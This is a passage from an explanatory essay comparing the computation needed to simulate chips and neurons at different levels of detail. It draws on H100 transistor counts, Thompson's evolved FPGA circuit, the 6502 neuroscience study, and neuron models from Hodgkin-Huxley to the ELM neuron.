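Engineers can use special hardware instead of software simulation. An *emulator* in this industry is a machine built to evaluate logic, such as Cadence's Palladium, which uses custom processors. An *FPGA prototype* is a copy of the design on FPGAs, like Monta's version of the 6502. According to Cadence (2025), software simulation runs at thousands of cycles per second, emulators at millions and FPGA prototypes at tens of millions. But FPGA prototypes can take much longer to prepare. *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware-Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance* (Ganpati, Tamura and Young, 2026) reports that preparing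 one design took about 10 minutes for an emulator and 12 hours for an FPGA. Engineers can also look at any signal inside an emulator, which makes it better for finding hardware faults. They tend to use FPGA prototypes for developing software.

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, says its engineers used Cadence's emulators and prototypes while developing the Blackwell generation of chips. An NVIDIA vice president quoted by TechPowerUp also reported reaching 50 MHz on a Synopsys prototyping system. A job of ten billion clock cycles would take five seconds on a finished 2 GHz chip. It would take about three minutes at 50 MHz, three hours on an emulator at 1 MHz, and 129 days at the speed at which Verilator simulates XiangShan.

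Ganpati and colleagues include a case from Skymizer, a Taiwanese company that was testing a chip design for running language models. The simulated chip had to produce two tokens (words or pieces of words) with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. This took 5.2 days in software simulation and 20 minutes on Palladium. For a model eight times as large, Palladium took 36 minutes, and Skymizer estimated that software simulation would have taken 77 days.

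Radxa's *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct* lists 35 tokens per second for the model running directly on a small computer with its own AI hardware. This is about 8 million times faster than Skymizer's software simulation and 21,000 times faster than the emulator. The machines differ, so neither ratio measures the overhead exactly, but the one for the software simulation is probably the right order of magnitude. According to Arm, even a phone's processor can read text into the model at more than 350 tokens per second.

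Simulations still run slower than the finished chips, even on better hosts, because the chips that engineers need to simulate keep growing too. The next processor is usually larger than the one that simulates it. Synopsys' *Software-Defined Hardware-Assisted Verification* puts the largest AI designs at 50 billion gates or more, while Cadence's biggest emulators hold 48 billion. A design of that size has to be spread over many chips, and signals take far longer to travel between chips than between neighbouring transistors. The host also needs many transistors to simulate each gate.

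### Counting the switches in an AI chip

Suppose an observer has a complete count of a chip's transistors and knows how fast they switch, but has no idea what the chip calculates. The observer might estimate the chip's computing power as:

**transistors × clock rate × share that switch in each cycle × operations per switch**

NVIDIA's H100, a chip for training and running AI models, is a good test because its maker publishes its arithmetic speed. According to NVIDIA (2022), it has 80 billion transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give a clock rate of 1.83 GHz for the version called SXM, and they put the typical share of transistors that switch in a cycle at about 10%, similar to the share of nodes that change in the 6502. With one operation per switch, the count is:

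80 × 10^9 × 1.83 × 10^9 × 0.1 × 1 ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 operations per second

NVIDIA's datasheet (2023) rates the chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This figure relies on skipping multiplications by zero. Without skipping, the rate is half as high, or about 10^15. The observer's count is therefore about 14,800 times the chip's rated speed.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

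| Assumptions | Count ÷ rated speed |
|---|---|
| As above | 14,800 |
| 1% of transistors switch in each cycle | 1,480 |
| 30% switch | 44,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, rated at about 2,000 trillion per second | 7,300 |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the general-purpose units, rated at 67 trillion | 220,000 |
| Ten operations to simulate each switch | 148,000 |
| PCIe version of the H100, with a 1.755 GHz clock | 18,600 |
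| Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip, 4-bit arithmetic, assumed 2 GHz | 1,300 |

The PCIe version's clock rate comes from its product brief (NVIDIA). NVIDIA says Rubin has 336 billion transistors and is rated at up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but doesn't state its clock rate. Rubin's ratio is lower partly because multiplying 4-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying 16-bit ones, so more of these operations fit on a chip.

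One H100 is enough to replace another, because the replacement only has to do the same arithmetic, not reproduce the switching. An observer who trusted the first count would conclude that it takes 14,800 H100s. Estimates of the brain's compute that count synapses and spikes use a similar multiplication.

The count is a more reasonable estimate of the work needed to simulate the chip switch by switch, but it is too low. One operation per switch is very optimistic, since *perfect6502* spends hundreds of host cycles on each small group of nodes. The rated speed may also overstate what the chip's users need, because it is the most arithmetic the chip can do, and a program may reach its result with less.

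The mismatch also exists outside AI chips. If 10% of a 6502's transistors switch in each cycle, its 38-cycle program for adding two 32-bit numbers involves about 13,000 switches.

### Where the transistors go

Ho and colleagues divide the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it does per clock cycle, which gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. They then estimate how many transistors a multiplication needs.

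A simple 4-bit multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It has 16 AND gates, one for each pair of digits, plus 8 full adders and 4 half adders (which add two bits without an incoming carry) to combine the results. An AND gate has 6 transistors, a full adder 28 and a half adder 12, for a total of 368. Ho and colleagues lower this to 300 because engineers can usually simplify a complete circuit. In a 16-bit multiplier, each number has four times as many digits, so there are 16 times as many pairs and about 4,800 transistors. If a tenth of them switch, one multiplication takes about 480 switches.

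Even a chip made entirely of multipliers would therefore have a 480-fold gap, because the observer counts switches while the chip's users count multiplications. The remaining factor of about 31 comes from the rest of the chip.

Some of the remaining transistors do other work, since the H100 also has 16,896 units for 32-bit arithmetic and circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, video decoding and communication with other chips. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of the chip's circuitry serves 16-bit arithmetic. Counting only that third still gives about 49,000 transistors per operation, ten times as many as the multiplier needs. They attribute the excess to control logic, which controls what the multipliers do and when, and to measures that make the chip faster or more reliable. Some of the chip is also unused, because NVIDIA enables only 132 of its 144 processing blocks in the SXM version.

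Memory accounts for about 5% of the H100's transistors. The chip has 50 megabytes of shared fast memory and another 256 kilobytes in each processing block, which comes to about 4 billion transistors at the usual six per bit. Most of them don't switch in any given cycle, so memory accounts for an even smaller share of the switching.

Moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. In figures that Ho and colleagues collect, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Sending one bit across the chip takes about 600 femtojoules, so moving a 16-bit number that far takes about 64 times as much energy as the operation, and fetching it from separate memory chips takes more than 500 times as much.

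Designers therefore try to use each number many times after it is fetched. Each second, Rubin can fetch up to 22 trillion bytes from its memory and do up to 50,000 trillion operations. To reach its rated speed, it must do about 2,300 operations for every byte it fetches. NVIDIA describes memory as the limit when a language model generates text, so the multipliers are idle part of the time then.

Ho and colleagues point out that more specialised chips have less overhead. A general-purpose processor needs a lot of control logic for each arithmetic unit, a GPU shares it among many units, and Google's TPU, designed for neural networks, shares it even more widely. But specialisation limits what a chip can do. Because of the difference in overhead, counting switches would overstate a general-purpose processor's arithmetic more than a specialised one's, even if both had the same number of transistors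 and the same clock rate.

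## Systems whose workings nobody has written down

MOS Technology published a list of the 6502's instructions, and NVIDIA publishes the H100's arithmetic speed. Programmers can use descriptions like these, which cover what a chip does but leave out its transistors, to write a substitute that takes little computation to run. Evolved systems have no such description. They include brains and a few small circuits that engineers have evolved, which are much easier to analyze than brains.

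### A circuit that evolved on a chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary search to configure an FPGA. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kHz square wave, a signal that switches between high and low, from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

The chip had a 64-by-64 grid of cells, and each cell could perform a simple logic function on signals from its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He allowed no clock and no timing components outside the chip. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds. Many people thought 100 such cells could not do the job.

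The search went as follows:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones from the whole population, choosing high scorers as parents more often. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped about three bits in each new string.
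4. It returned to step 2 with the new strings.

The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes were gone by about generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. Earlier attempts had failed because their scoring checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, so slight improvements did not raise the score.

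To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values one at a time and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, and fixing one of them nearly stopped it working. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

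The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly within about 5 degrees of 31°C, the temperature range during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered for one of the tones. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model.

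### Why simulating it didn't work

Later tests showed roughly how the circuit tells the tones apart. It responds to how long the input stays high, which is 0.05 milliseconds for the fast tone and 0.5 milliseconds for the slow one. When the input drops, the output takes the correct value within 200 nanoseconds. But the circuit's logic settles within a few tens of nanoseconds of the input going high. After that, nothing switches until the input drops again, and the circuit's power consumption falls to its resting level.

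Something in the silicon must therefore change slowly while the logic is static. The researchers guessed that a stray capacitance gains or loses charge, but they couldn't confirm it. The change affects how part of the circuit begins to oscillate when the input drops, and the remaining cells turn that difference into a steady output. The cells with no wired path to the output lie next to the wires that carry these signals and probably alter the signals' timing.

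The researchers simulated the circuit as logic gates, trying many delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never distinguished the tones. A copy built from separate chips also failed. The researchers successfully modeled the later stages, which turn the oscillation into an output. Thompson had the exact setting of every cell, a description as complete as the 6502's netlist. That level of detail was enough to reproduce the 6502 but not this circuit, because this circuit's timing depends on a physical effect that a netlist doesn't include.

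Thompson remarks that the task would be trivial with a clock, and a program has one if it reads the input at regular intervals. A program that takes 100,000 samples per second can add 1 to a counter for every sample in which the input is high. When the input drops, it sets the output to 1 if the count is below 20 and to 0 otherwise, then resets the counter. The count reaches about 5 for the fast tone and 50 for the slow one. At four operations per sample, the program needs 400,000 operations per second.

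The table compares this with two simulations of the 32 active cells. The gate-level estimate assumes that each gate updates every 5 nanoseconds while the input is low and that each update takes 20 operations. The circuit-level estimate assumes 50 transistors per cell, which is a guess, and BSIM4's 642 operations per transistor. It also assumes three rounds of Newton's method per step and ten steps per nanosecond while the input is low.

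| Method | Operations per second | Overhead factor | Tells the tones apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a counter | 400,000 | 1 | Yes |
| Simulated gates with delays | about 60 billion | about 160,000 | No |
| Simulated transistors with voltages | about 1.5 × 10^16 | about 40 billion | Only if the model includes the unknown effect |

The last row would take about 150 of the V100 graphics chips that Carlsmith lists. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or more, but that hardly matters next to an overhead factor in the billions.

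A programmer can write the counter program without knowing how the circuit works, but needs a definition of the job, which Thompson supplied when he chose the two tones and the scoring rule. The program doesn't copy everything the circuit does. For example, when the input is between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz, the circuit's output flickers between 0 and 5 volts, and anyone who wanted that behaviour would have to measure it and add it to the program.

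### Later evolved circuits

Research of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued Thompson's chip, because manufacturers kept the format of newer chips' settings secret. Programmers eventually worked out the format for a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used this chip to evolve a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate (*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, 2021). They loaded the circuit onto three more chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different rate. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the rate by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped. After the chip was refrigerated, the circuit worked only once it had warmed up.

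Some of this variation would occur without evolution. Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple oscillator by hand, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four chips. A designer who knows about such differences can allow for them, but an evolutionary search on a single chip doesn't select for circuits that tolerate them. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* describes a later replication of Thompson's experiment, which produced a working tone discriminator on the same type of modern chip.

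A search can also use things outside the chip. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator from transistors and a grid of switches. The search instead produced a radio receiver, which met the goal by picking up a signal from its surroundings. A perfect simulation of the circuit's transistors would have produced no oscillation unless it included the radio waves in the room.

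### Neuroscience methods on a known processor

Thompson's circuit had 32 active cells, and careful analysis still left its timing mechanism unexplained. Neuroscientists study far larger systems and usually can't check their conclusions against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the simulated 6502, whose workings are fully known. They treated three games as the chip's behaviours: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulator ran at about 1,000 clock cycles per second and had no model of the controls, so nobody played the games. It only started each one and ran it for ten simulated seconds.

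Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether the game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped just one. (These add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

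The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game fails without them because the instructions it uses at the start happen to need them. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip has "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

The other analyses also turned up real patterns:

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
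|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by how they connect | Groups that store bits, invert signals or control a shared bus | How the groups work together to carry out instructions |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last dot drawn | A few transistors that closely follow brightness | None of the five examples controls brightness directly |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across the whole set, as in brains | What the transistors are doing together |
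| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions and resemble brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The instruction decoder affects the status bits, and the registers affect the accumulator (the main register for arithmetic) | No effect of the accumulator on the registers in *Pitfall*, and a false link between two parts of the decoder in *Donkey Kong* |
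| Summarising all the transistors' activity with six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

None of these methods showed what an engineering student learns, that a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an adder. A programmer needs to know this to write an emulator. Jonas and Kording had a complete record of the chip's wiring and activity and could simulate it exactly, but only by the slow method. The emulator *beebjit* is far faster because its author knew what each instruction does.

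### What the replies recommend

Jonas and Kording don't think the chip is beyond neuroscientists. They think better experiments would have helped, such as running the same arithmetic operation repeatedly while disabling transistors. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have searched for one. They warn against generalising from processors to brains, since a neuron has far more inputs than a transistor and there are hundreds of types of neuron.

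Part of the problem is the method of disabling one element at a time. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* points out that even disabling every element in turn can mislead, because the parts of a network depend on each other and local damage can affect distant areas. For instance, if either of two parts can do a job alone, this method will make both seem unnecessary.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the processor study to question whether scientists should try to infer the processes behind behaviour from the hardware. The 6502's operations can be drawn as a flow chart, but interventions on its transistors didn't reveal the chart. Careful study of behaviour would at least define the task, as Thompson's scoring rule did for the tone circuit.

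*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that Jonas and Kording had all the data they needed but lacked a theory of which structures perform which functions. A 2021 study of the fruit fly's sense of direction, *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, supports the value of theory. It worked out the effective wiring of a circuit of fewer than 100 neurons, then calculated the connection strengths that would make the circuit a ring attractor, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. The ring attractor was already an established idea, so there was a known mechanism to look for.

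The replies also differ on what counts as success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) requires a simplified model to preserve both a circuit's outputs and how the circuit computes them. The counter program would fail this test as an explanation of Thompson's circuit, though its outputs are enough for someone who only wants to tell tones apart.

### Why designed chips have levels

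Engineers have three main ways to stop small physical differences from affecting what a digital chip does.

A *noise margin* is the amount by which a voltage can be wrong and still count as the right bit. In a typical 5-volt chip, a gate's output is within 0.1 volts of 0 or 5, and the next gate reads anything below 1.5 volts as 0 and anything above 3.5 as 1. A disturbance of up to 1.4 volts doesn't change the bit. The next gate also outputs a voltage close to 0 or 5, so errors don't build up as a signal passes through thousands of gates.

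The clock deals with differences in timing. Some gates are slower than others, and an adder outputs wrong sums until its carries settle. The registers store a result only at the clock tick, so these delays are harmless if the signal arrives before the tick.

Designers also divide a chip into modules that affect each other only through a few wires. Thompson explains that people must limit how parts interact because nobody could design a circuit while keeping track of every electronic and electromagnetic effect in it. These limits help programmers, who can replace a module with a short piece of code that gives the same signals on those wires.

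These protections work only when people use the chip as its designers intended, so the results of some undefined 6502 instructions depend on the actual voltages in the chip.

Thompson's circuit has some of this separation. Its cells push their outputs towards 0 or 5 volts, and the high half of each input cycle resets the logic, somewhat as a clock would. Researchers could therefore describe much of the circuit as ordinary logic gates. But nothing in the search favoured keeping the parts isolated or preventing a slow change in the silicon from affecting the result. The score rewarded a clean output, so the search produced one, but the circuit's internal timing depends on physical details.

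The brain's protections are less clear. A neuron's spike is roughly all-or-nothing, which should help in the same way as a noise margin. But Jonas and Kording note that the spike only approximately describes a neuron's effects, since signalling chemicals also spread outside the connections between cells. They also mention that brain rhythms may act as clocks, and that specialists disagree about how to divide the brain into areas. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* concludes that we don't know whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* is more optimistic that the approach used for electronics can carry over, even though networks of neurons don't resemble networks of transistors.

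### Can a noisy brain depend on fine detail?

Arguably, the brain must have levels even if nobody designed them. The same signal can affect a neuron more strongly at one moment than at the next, partly because molecules move randomly, yet people reliably recognise faces and finish sentences. If the brain works despite this noise, its performance can't depend on the exact position of each molecule, so a model that replaces the molecules with an average, plus random variation if necessary, should perform just as well.

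This seems right for details that vary at random, but it doesn't justify every simplification. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs of equal size, each randomly wrong by about 10%. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is wrong by only about 0.1% (10% divided by the square root of 10,000). But if a simplified model makes every input 10% too strong, the total is also 10% too strong. A brain might well tolerate the random errors but not the uniform one.

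A system can also tolerate one kind of disturbance and fail under another. The 6502 works despite small changes in voltage, but there are 1,560 transistors that each stop all three games if stuck. Brains usually cope better with the loss of a part, although Jonas and Kording note that losing a single neuron can noticeably change the behaviour of a fly or a roundworm.

Some fine details are reliable. The unknown effect in Thompson's circuit is tiny, but it happens in the same way on every pulse, and the circuit needs it. The noise argument doesn't rule out similarly reliable details in neurons, such as slow chemical changes that record recent activity.

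Natural selection may have made brains less dependent on such details than Thompson's circuit, because genes have to build working brains in many animals whose cells all differ slightly. Thompson proposed a similar test for circuits. Each candidate would be tried on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and would score well only if it worked on all of them. Researchers later evolved a tone discriminator that worked over a wide range of temperatures.

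But learning adjusts each brain to its own cells, much as the search fitted Thompson's circuit to one corner of a chip. Connection strengths copied from a brain into a simplified model might therefore work badly at first. When Thompson moved his final population to another part of the chip, the previous best circuit got worse, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population had a perfect circuit again. The old settings depended on the physical details of one patch of silicon, but other settings could do the same task elsewhere.

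Noise also limits how precisely a model needs to represent each quantity. If a connection's strength varies at random by about a tenth of its full range, only about ten levels are distinguishable, and a little over three bits are enough to store the strength. We can't infer from this how many such quantities a neuron has, or how often a model has to update them.

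## Single neurons: detailed models and cheaper substitutes

The number of variables a neuron model needs depends on how much of the cell's behaviour it should reproduce. Neuroscientists have modelled single cells with one variable and with thousands, and since 2020 they have trained networks to imitate the largest models. We can therefore compare the computation required at several levels of description, as with the 6502.

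Neurons signal to each other with *spikes*, voltage pulses that last about a millisecond. A neuron receives them at *synapses*, the junctions between cells, most of which lie on a tree of thin branches called *dendrites*. A spike reaching a synapse releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Ions (electrically charged atoms) flow through the channels and change the voltage across the membrane, and the change spreads along the dendrites to the cell body. If the voltage there rises far enough, other channels open and the neuron fires its own spike, which travels along a fibre to thousands of other cells.

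### A cell as an electrical circuit

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard equations for a spike in 1952:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current coming in. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium, by potassium and by a general leak. Each g is the largest conductance that kind of channel can have, and each E is the voltage at which its current would stop. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels have opened. Each has its own equation, such as

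dm/dt = α(V) × (1 − m) − β(V) × m

where α and β are the rates of opening and closing, which depend on the voltage.

This is Kirchhoff's current law again. The membrane is a capacitor, and the channels are resistors whose conductance changes with voltage. A biophysically detailed model extends the circuit over the whole cell:

1. The modeller cuts the dendrites and cell body into short pieces, or *compartments*, and gives each a single voltage.
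2. Each compartment gets its own version of the equation, with terms for its channels and synapses and for the current flowing to and from its neighbours.
3. At each time step, a small fraction of a millisecond, the program updates the channels and then solves for all the voltages together, because each depends on its neighbours.
4. When the voltage in the cell body shoots up, the program records a spike.

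SPICE does much the same for transistors. Neurons are easier to simulate in one respect. Their branches don't form loops, so the equations that link the voltages are quick to solve.

### What the simple models cost

Many researchers leave out the dendrites and model the neuron as a single compartment or a point. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the floating-point operations that such models need to simulate one neuron for one millisecond. The last column multiplies his counts by 1,000, to cover one second, and by 10^11, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain.

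| Model | Variables | Time step | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 | 1 ms | 5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 1 ms | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 2 | 0.25 ms | 72 | 7 × 10^15 |
| Morris–Lecar | 2 | 0.1 ms | 600 | 6 × 10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 4 | 0.1 ms | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

An integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its input, lets the voltage leak away, and fires and resets when the voltage crosses a threshold. Izhikevich's own model has a second variable, u, that opposes the voltage v:

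dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program records a spike, sets v to c and adds d to u. By changing a, b, c and d, Izhikevich reproduced 20 kinds of behaviour seen in real neurons, such as firing in bursts or firing more slowly as an input continues. The integrate-and-fire model reproduces only a few of these, and he calls it one of the worst models to use in simulations.

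The Hodgkin–Huxley model needs shorter time steps because it traces the shape of each spike, whereas the models that need the least computation replace the spike with a reset. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, dispute the size of the gap in computation. They found that the Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich models need comparable amounts of computation when each uses time steps that give an accurate solution, and that only the integrate-and-fire model clearly needs less. The hundredfold difference in the table therefore depends on accepting a rough solution of Izhikevich's equations, which may be fine for a user who wants realistic firing patterns and doesn't need an exact solution.

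The total also depends on how many operations an exponential counts as. Izhikevich assumes ten, so the six exponentials in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations make up half of the 120 operations in each step. The survey *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026) counts an exponential as one operation, which would cut the total to 66.

These totals leave out delivering spikes to synapses. They also include updating every neuron at every step, although most neurons fire less than once per second. Carlsmith reports the computer scientist Paul Christiano's suggestion that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over many steps and then work out all its spikes for that period at once.

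### A network that imitated a cortical cell

None of these models has dendrites, and real dendrites do more than carry current to the cell body. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how much more they do by training neural networks to imitate a detailed neuron model and looking for the smallest network that succeeded.

The detailed model, which Hay and colleagues published in 2011, represents a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the rat cortex. Its dendrites have 12 kinds of ion channel. Beniaguev and colleagues put one excitatory synapse (which makes a spike more likely) and one inhibitory synapse (which makes it less likely) on each of 639 dendritic segments. They sent random spikes to all 1,278 synapses and recorded the voltage in the cell body and the output spikes. The network had to predict both for each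 millisecond from the preceding inputs alone.

They evaluated the spike predictions by *AUC*, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| What the network imitated | Smallest network found | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 |
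| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Complete layer 5 cell | 7 convolutional layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

For the complete cell, the network's voltage was typically off by 0.71 millivolts. An AUC of 0.99 makes the spike predictions look more accurate than they are, because the cell fires in only about one millisecond out of a thousand. Beniaguev and colleagues set the network's threshold so that it falsely predicted a spike in 0.2% of the milliseconds without one, which is about two false alarms for each real spike. Some of these false alarms are only slightly mistimed, since a prediction that is one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

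NMDA receptors are channels that open fully only when the chemical signal arrives and the local voltage is already raised. A synapse with these receptors therefore has more effect if its neighbours have recently been active, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. Without NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate the cell, even though the cell still had all its other channels and its full dendritic tree. Four hidden units were enough to imitate a single branch with nine NMDA synapses. The complete cell was difficult to imitate because many such branches interact.

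Beniaguev and colleagues concluded that networks of cortical neurons are "deeper" and potentially more powerful than their wiring suggests. The final version of their paper appeared in *Neuron* in 2021. That year, Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* presented the result as a measure of how much more complex a biological neuron is than an artificial one.

The network also takes a lot of computation. In Carlsmith's calculation, its first layer performs 1,278 inputs × 35 time points × 128 channels, or 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond, and the other six layers add 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so the total is about 18 million FLOP per millisecond, 15,000 times as much as for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Simulating one cell this way takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and simulating 10^11 cells would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

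Carlsmith gives a very loose figure of 10^10 FLOP per millisecond for the detailed model itself, or 10^24 FLOP/s for a brain. He multiplied the network's operations by about 1,000, because Beniaguev and colleagues reported that the network ran some 2,000 times faster than the detailed model. Counting the model's parts gives a much lower figure. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have two kinds of voltage-controlled channel and take 120 operations per step, so a compartment with 12 kinds might take 720. With 639 compartments and 40 steps per millisecond, the total is 18 million FLOP per millisecond, about the same as for the network. My count could be off by a factor of several, but it is unlikely to be off by a factor of 500. If it is roughly right, the network ran faster mostly because its arithmetic suits a graphics processor, and hardly at all because it does less arithmetic.

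Beniaguev and colleagues and Carlsmith all caution against treating the network's size as a measure of the neuron's complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size an upper bound, because a different design might need fewer parameters, and they published their data so that others could look for one. Carlsmith adds that needing X to predict Y doesn't mean that Y can do whatever X can. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a real layer 5 neuron directly by teaching it to classify handwritten digits, as a seven-layer network can. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

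### The same cell with 5,329 parameters

Three years later, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same cell on the same data with a far smaller model. Their ELM neuron works through these steps every millisecond:

1. Each input spike leaves a trace that fades over about 5 milliseconds.
2. In a version called Branch-ELM, the model adds up the traces of neighbouring synapses, giving one total for each of 45 branches.
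3. A small network with one hidden layer combines these totals with the neuron's current memory.
4. The result updates 15 or 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own rate.
5. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the voltage and the probability of a spike.

The table compares models trained on the detailed cell. The FLOP figures are estimates that assume a model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, in one multiplication and one addition.

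| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOP per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2,600 |
| ELM with one memory unit and no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.9255 | 2,600 |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 11,000 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 16,000 |
| ELM | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 110,000 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 530,000 |
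| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | about 10 million | 0.9911 | 18 million |

The smallest Branch-ELM needs about 1,700 times less arithmetic than the original network and predicts the voltage slightly better. An event-driven version could reduce the arithmetic further, because more than half of the model's parameters are synapse weights, but on average no more than about 16 input spikes arrive in a millisecond. All the traces fade at the same rate, so a program could keep one running total per branch and add to it only when a spike arrives. That would leave about 5,000 FLOP per millisecond, four times the Hodgkin–Huxley figure, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. This probably still overstates the total for a human brain, because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each.

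Most of the saving came from a better match between the model and the cell. The convolutional network has no memory, so it reprocesses a long stretch of past input every millisecond, whereas a neuron's voltage and channels retain the effects of past input. Branch-ELM also uses knowledge of the anatomy. The data list the inputs in roughly the order of their synapses along the dendrites, and the predictions got worse when Spieler and colleagues disrupted that order.

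The cell still needed between 10 and 20 memory units, and removing the hidden layer made the predictions considerably worse. A substitute can be smaller if less accuracy is required. The threshold of 0.991 comes from Beniaguev and colleagues' network, and nobody has shown that a brain needs its neurons to be that predictable.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several newer substitutes imitate human neurons, and some are meant to reproduce recordings from real cells. Modellers usually fit many versions of a detailed model to one neuron, because a single version always gives the same response to the same input and the real cell doesn't. *NOBLE* (2025) describes a single network that can imitate any of these versions, and versions in between, 4,200 times faster than the standard numerical solver. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the method from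 one neuron to an entire cell type, a group of neurons that share a pattern of gene activity. These networks predict the response to a current injected into the cell body, so they don't have to imitate how dendrites process input from thousands of synapses.

*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) keeps the ion-channel equations for the cell body and replaces the rest of the cell with a small neural network that learns how much current the dendrites supply. The hybrid model is up to 10 times faster than the model with all the compartments. A version with only adjustable constants and no neural network fitted the cell less well.

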